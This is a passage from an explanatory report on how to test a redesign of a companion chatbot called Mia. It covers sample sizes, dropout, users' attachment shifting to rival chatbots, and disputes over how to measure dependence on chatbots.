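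Mia's redesign changes less than that trial did, so its effect may well be smaller. To detect a 3-point difference, the team would need 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 9, or 1,568 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number because the formula divides by d squared. The number also rises with the assumed spread, so with a standard deviation of 35 instead of 30, the 6-point test would need about 534 people per group.

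The four-version design can test each change for a 6-point effect with 784 people, in four groups of 196. Half of all participants get the name and face and half get relationship-seeking behaviour, so each test compares 392 people with 392 others. The team may also want to know whether removing the name and face matters more when the behaviour is relationship-seeking. Detecting a 6-point difference between the effect with that behaviour and the effect without it takes four times as many people, or 3,136 in all.

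These numbers refer to people who answer the final survey. If 30% drop out, the team must recruit 560 per group to end with 392. Recruiting more won't help if the missing people differ from those who stay, for example because the most attached users of the plain version left for a rival. The company should pay people to answer the survey even if they have stopped using the app.

The redesign may have had an effect even if the result isn't significant. With 392 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points either way, so the redesign could have reduced distress by 4 points even if the groups came out exactly equal. With 1,568 per group, the margin is 2.1 points, and the team could say with some confidence that any effect was small.

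### Counting only one's own app

The company will be tempted to use the data it already has, such as how often people open Mia and how they rate it. Here is how that could go wrong, with invented figures for the share of each group attached to a chatbot after six months:

| | Warm version | Plain version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to Mia | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Attached only to another chatbot | 5% | 12% | −7 points |
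| Attached to any chatbot | 35% | 32% | 3 points |

The company's own records would show that attachment had fallen by a third, but most of that attachment would have moved outside the app, and the true reduction would be 3 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't prevent this mistake because the company measures attachment only within the app.

Relocation also means the study needs more participants. By a similar calculation for percentages, detecting the fall from 30% to 20% would take about 290 people per group, while detecting the fall from 35% to 32% would take about 3,880. A team that chose its sample size based on its own app would probably find a large reduction there and nothing significant overall, and might wrongly report the first result as the more reliable one.

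A legal change in China could make relocation easier. Article 16 gives users the right to copy their chat records, which is good for privacy and choice but also lets someone who dislikes the new Mia take a year of conversations to another chatbot. Companies can't see what users do there, so researchers have to ask users or get their permission to collect screen-time records covering every app.

### The dispute over dependence scales

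Researchers disagree about how to tell when someone is dependent on a chatbot. Many questionnaires on technology use borrow from research on addiction and ask whether people think about the product often, use it to improve their mood, feel bad without it and have failed to cut down. But the first three also describe friendship. Someone who thinks about their sister every day, calls her when upset and misses her when she travels would score high on all three, but that wouldn't be a reason to see her less.

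JCOTS defines emotional dependency as deep and sometimes obsessive attachment that leads to grief, anxiety or distress when an update changes the chatbot. By that definition, a person who grieved for GPT-4o for a week while working, sleeping and seeing friends as usual might count as harmed by dependence, even though attachment alone could explain their grief.

A fair objection is that if researchers count only people who have lost sleep, friends or a job, they will notice the problem too late to prevent it. Such losses do occur. JCOTS cites a study of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers who used Character.AI, some of whom described obsessive use, lost sleep, falling grades and isolation. A questionnaire that detected early signs would be valuable if those signs predict the harm.

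Regulators are already relying on providers to identify dependent users, though nobody has yet shown that they can. China requires providers to recognise users who show signs of excessive dependence, and one of Virginia's failed bills would have required something similar. If a companion AI called Mia had 10,000 users, 300 of them dependent, a detector that correctly flagged 80% of the dependent users and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 240 dependent users and 970 others. About four out of five warnings would go to people who didn't need one. If each warning says only that Mia is an AI, the mistakes may just be annoying. They would matter more if the company locked the account or called the user's emergency contact.

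Until a better scale exists, Mia's team should report attachment and dependence separately, and use "dependence" only for people who have tried to cut down and failed, or whose sleep, work or relationships have suffered. The team could also check the questionnaire against behaviour by asking volunteers to go a week without the app, with support available. If high scorers managed the week as easily as everyone else and saw their friends just as often, the scale would be measuring how much they liked Mia.
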